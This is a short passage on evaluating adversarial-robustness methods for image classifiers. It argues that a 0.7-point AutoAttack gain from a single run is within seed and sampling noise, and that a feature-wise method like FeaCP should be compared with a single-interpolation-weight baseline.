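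Several seeds are necessary because many of the claimed gains are small. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 50%, the random choice of images alone gives a margin of error of about one percentage point for a single network. Testing all the networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but retraining with another seed adds further variation. A single-run gain of 0.7 points under AutoAttack, such as the one for guided interpolation, is too small to establish that a method improves robustness.

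For a feature-wise method such as FeaCP, the decisive comparison is with a network trained on examples made with a single interpolation weight. If the two networks are equally robust under the strongest attack, the thousands of separate weights have added computation to the search without improving robustness.
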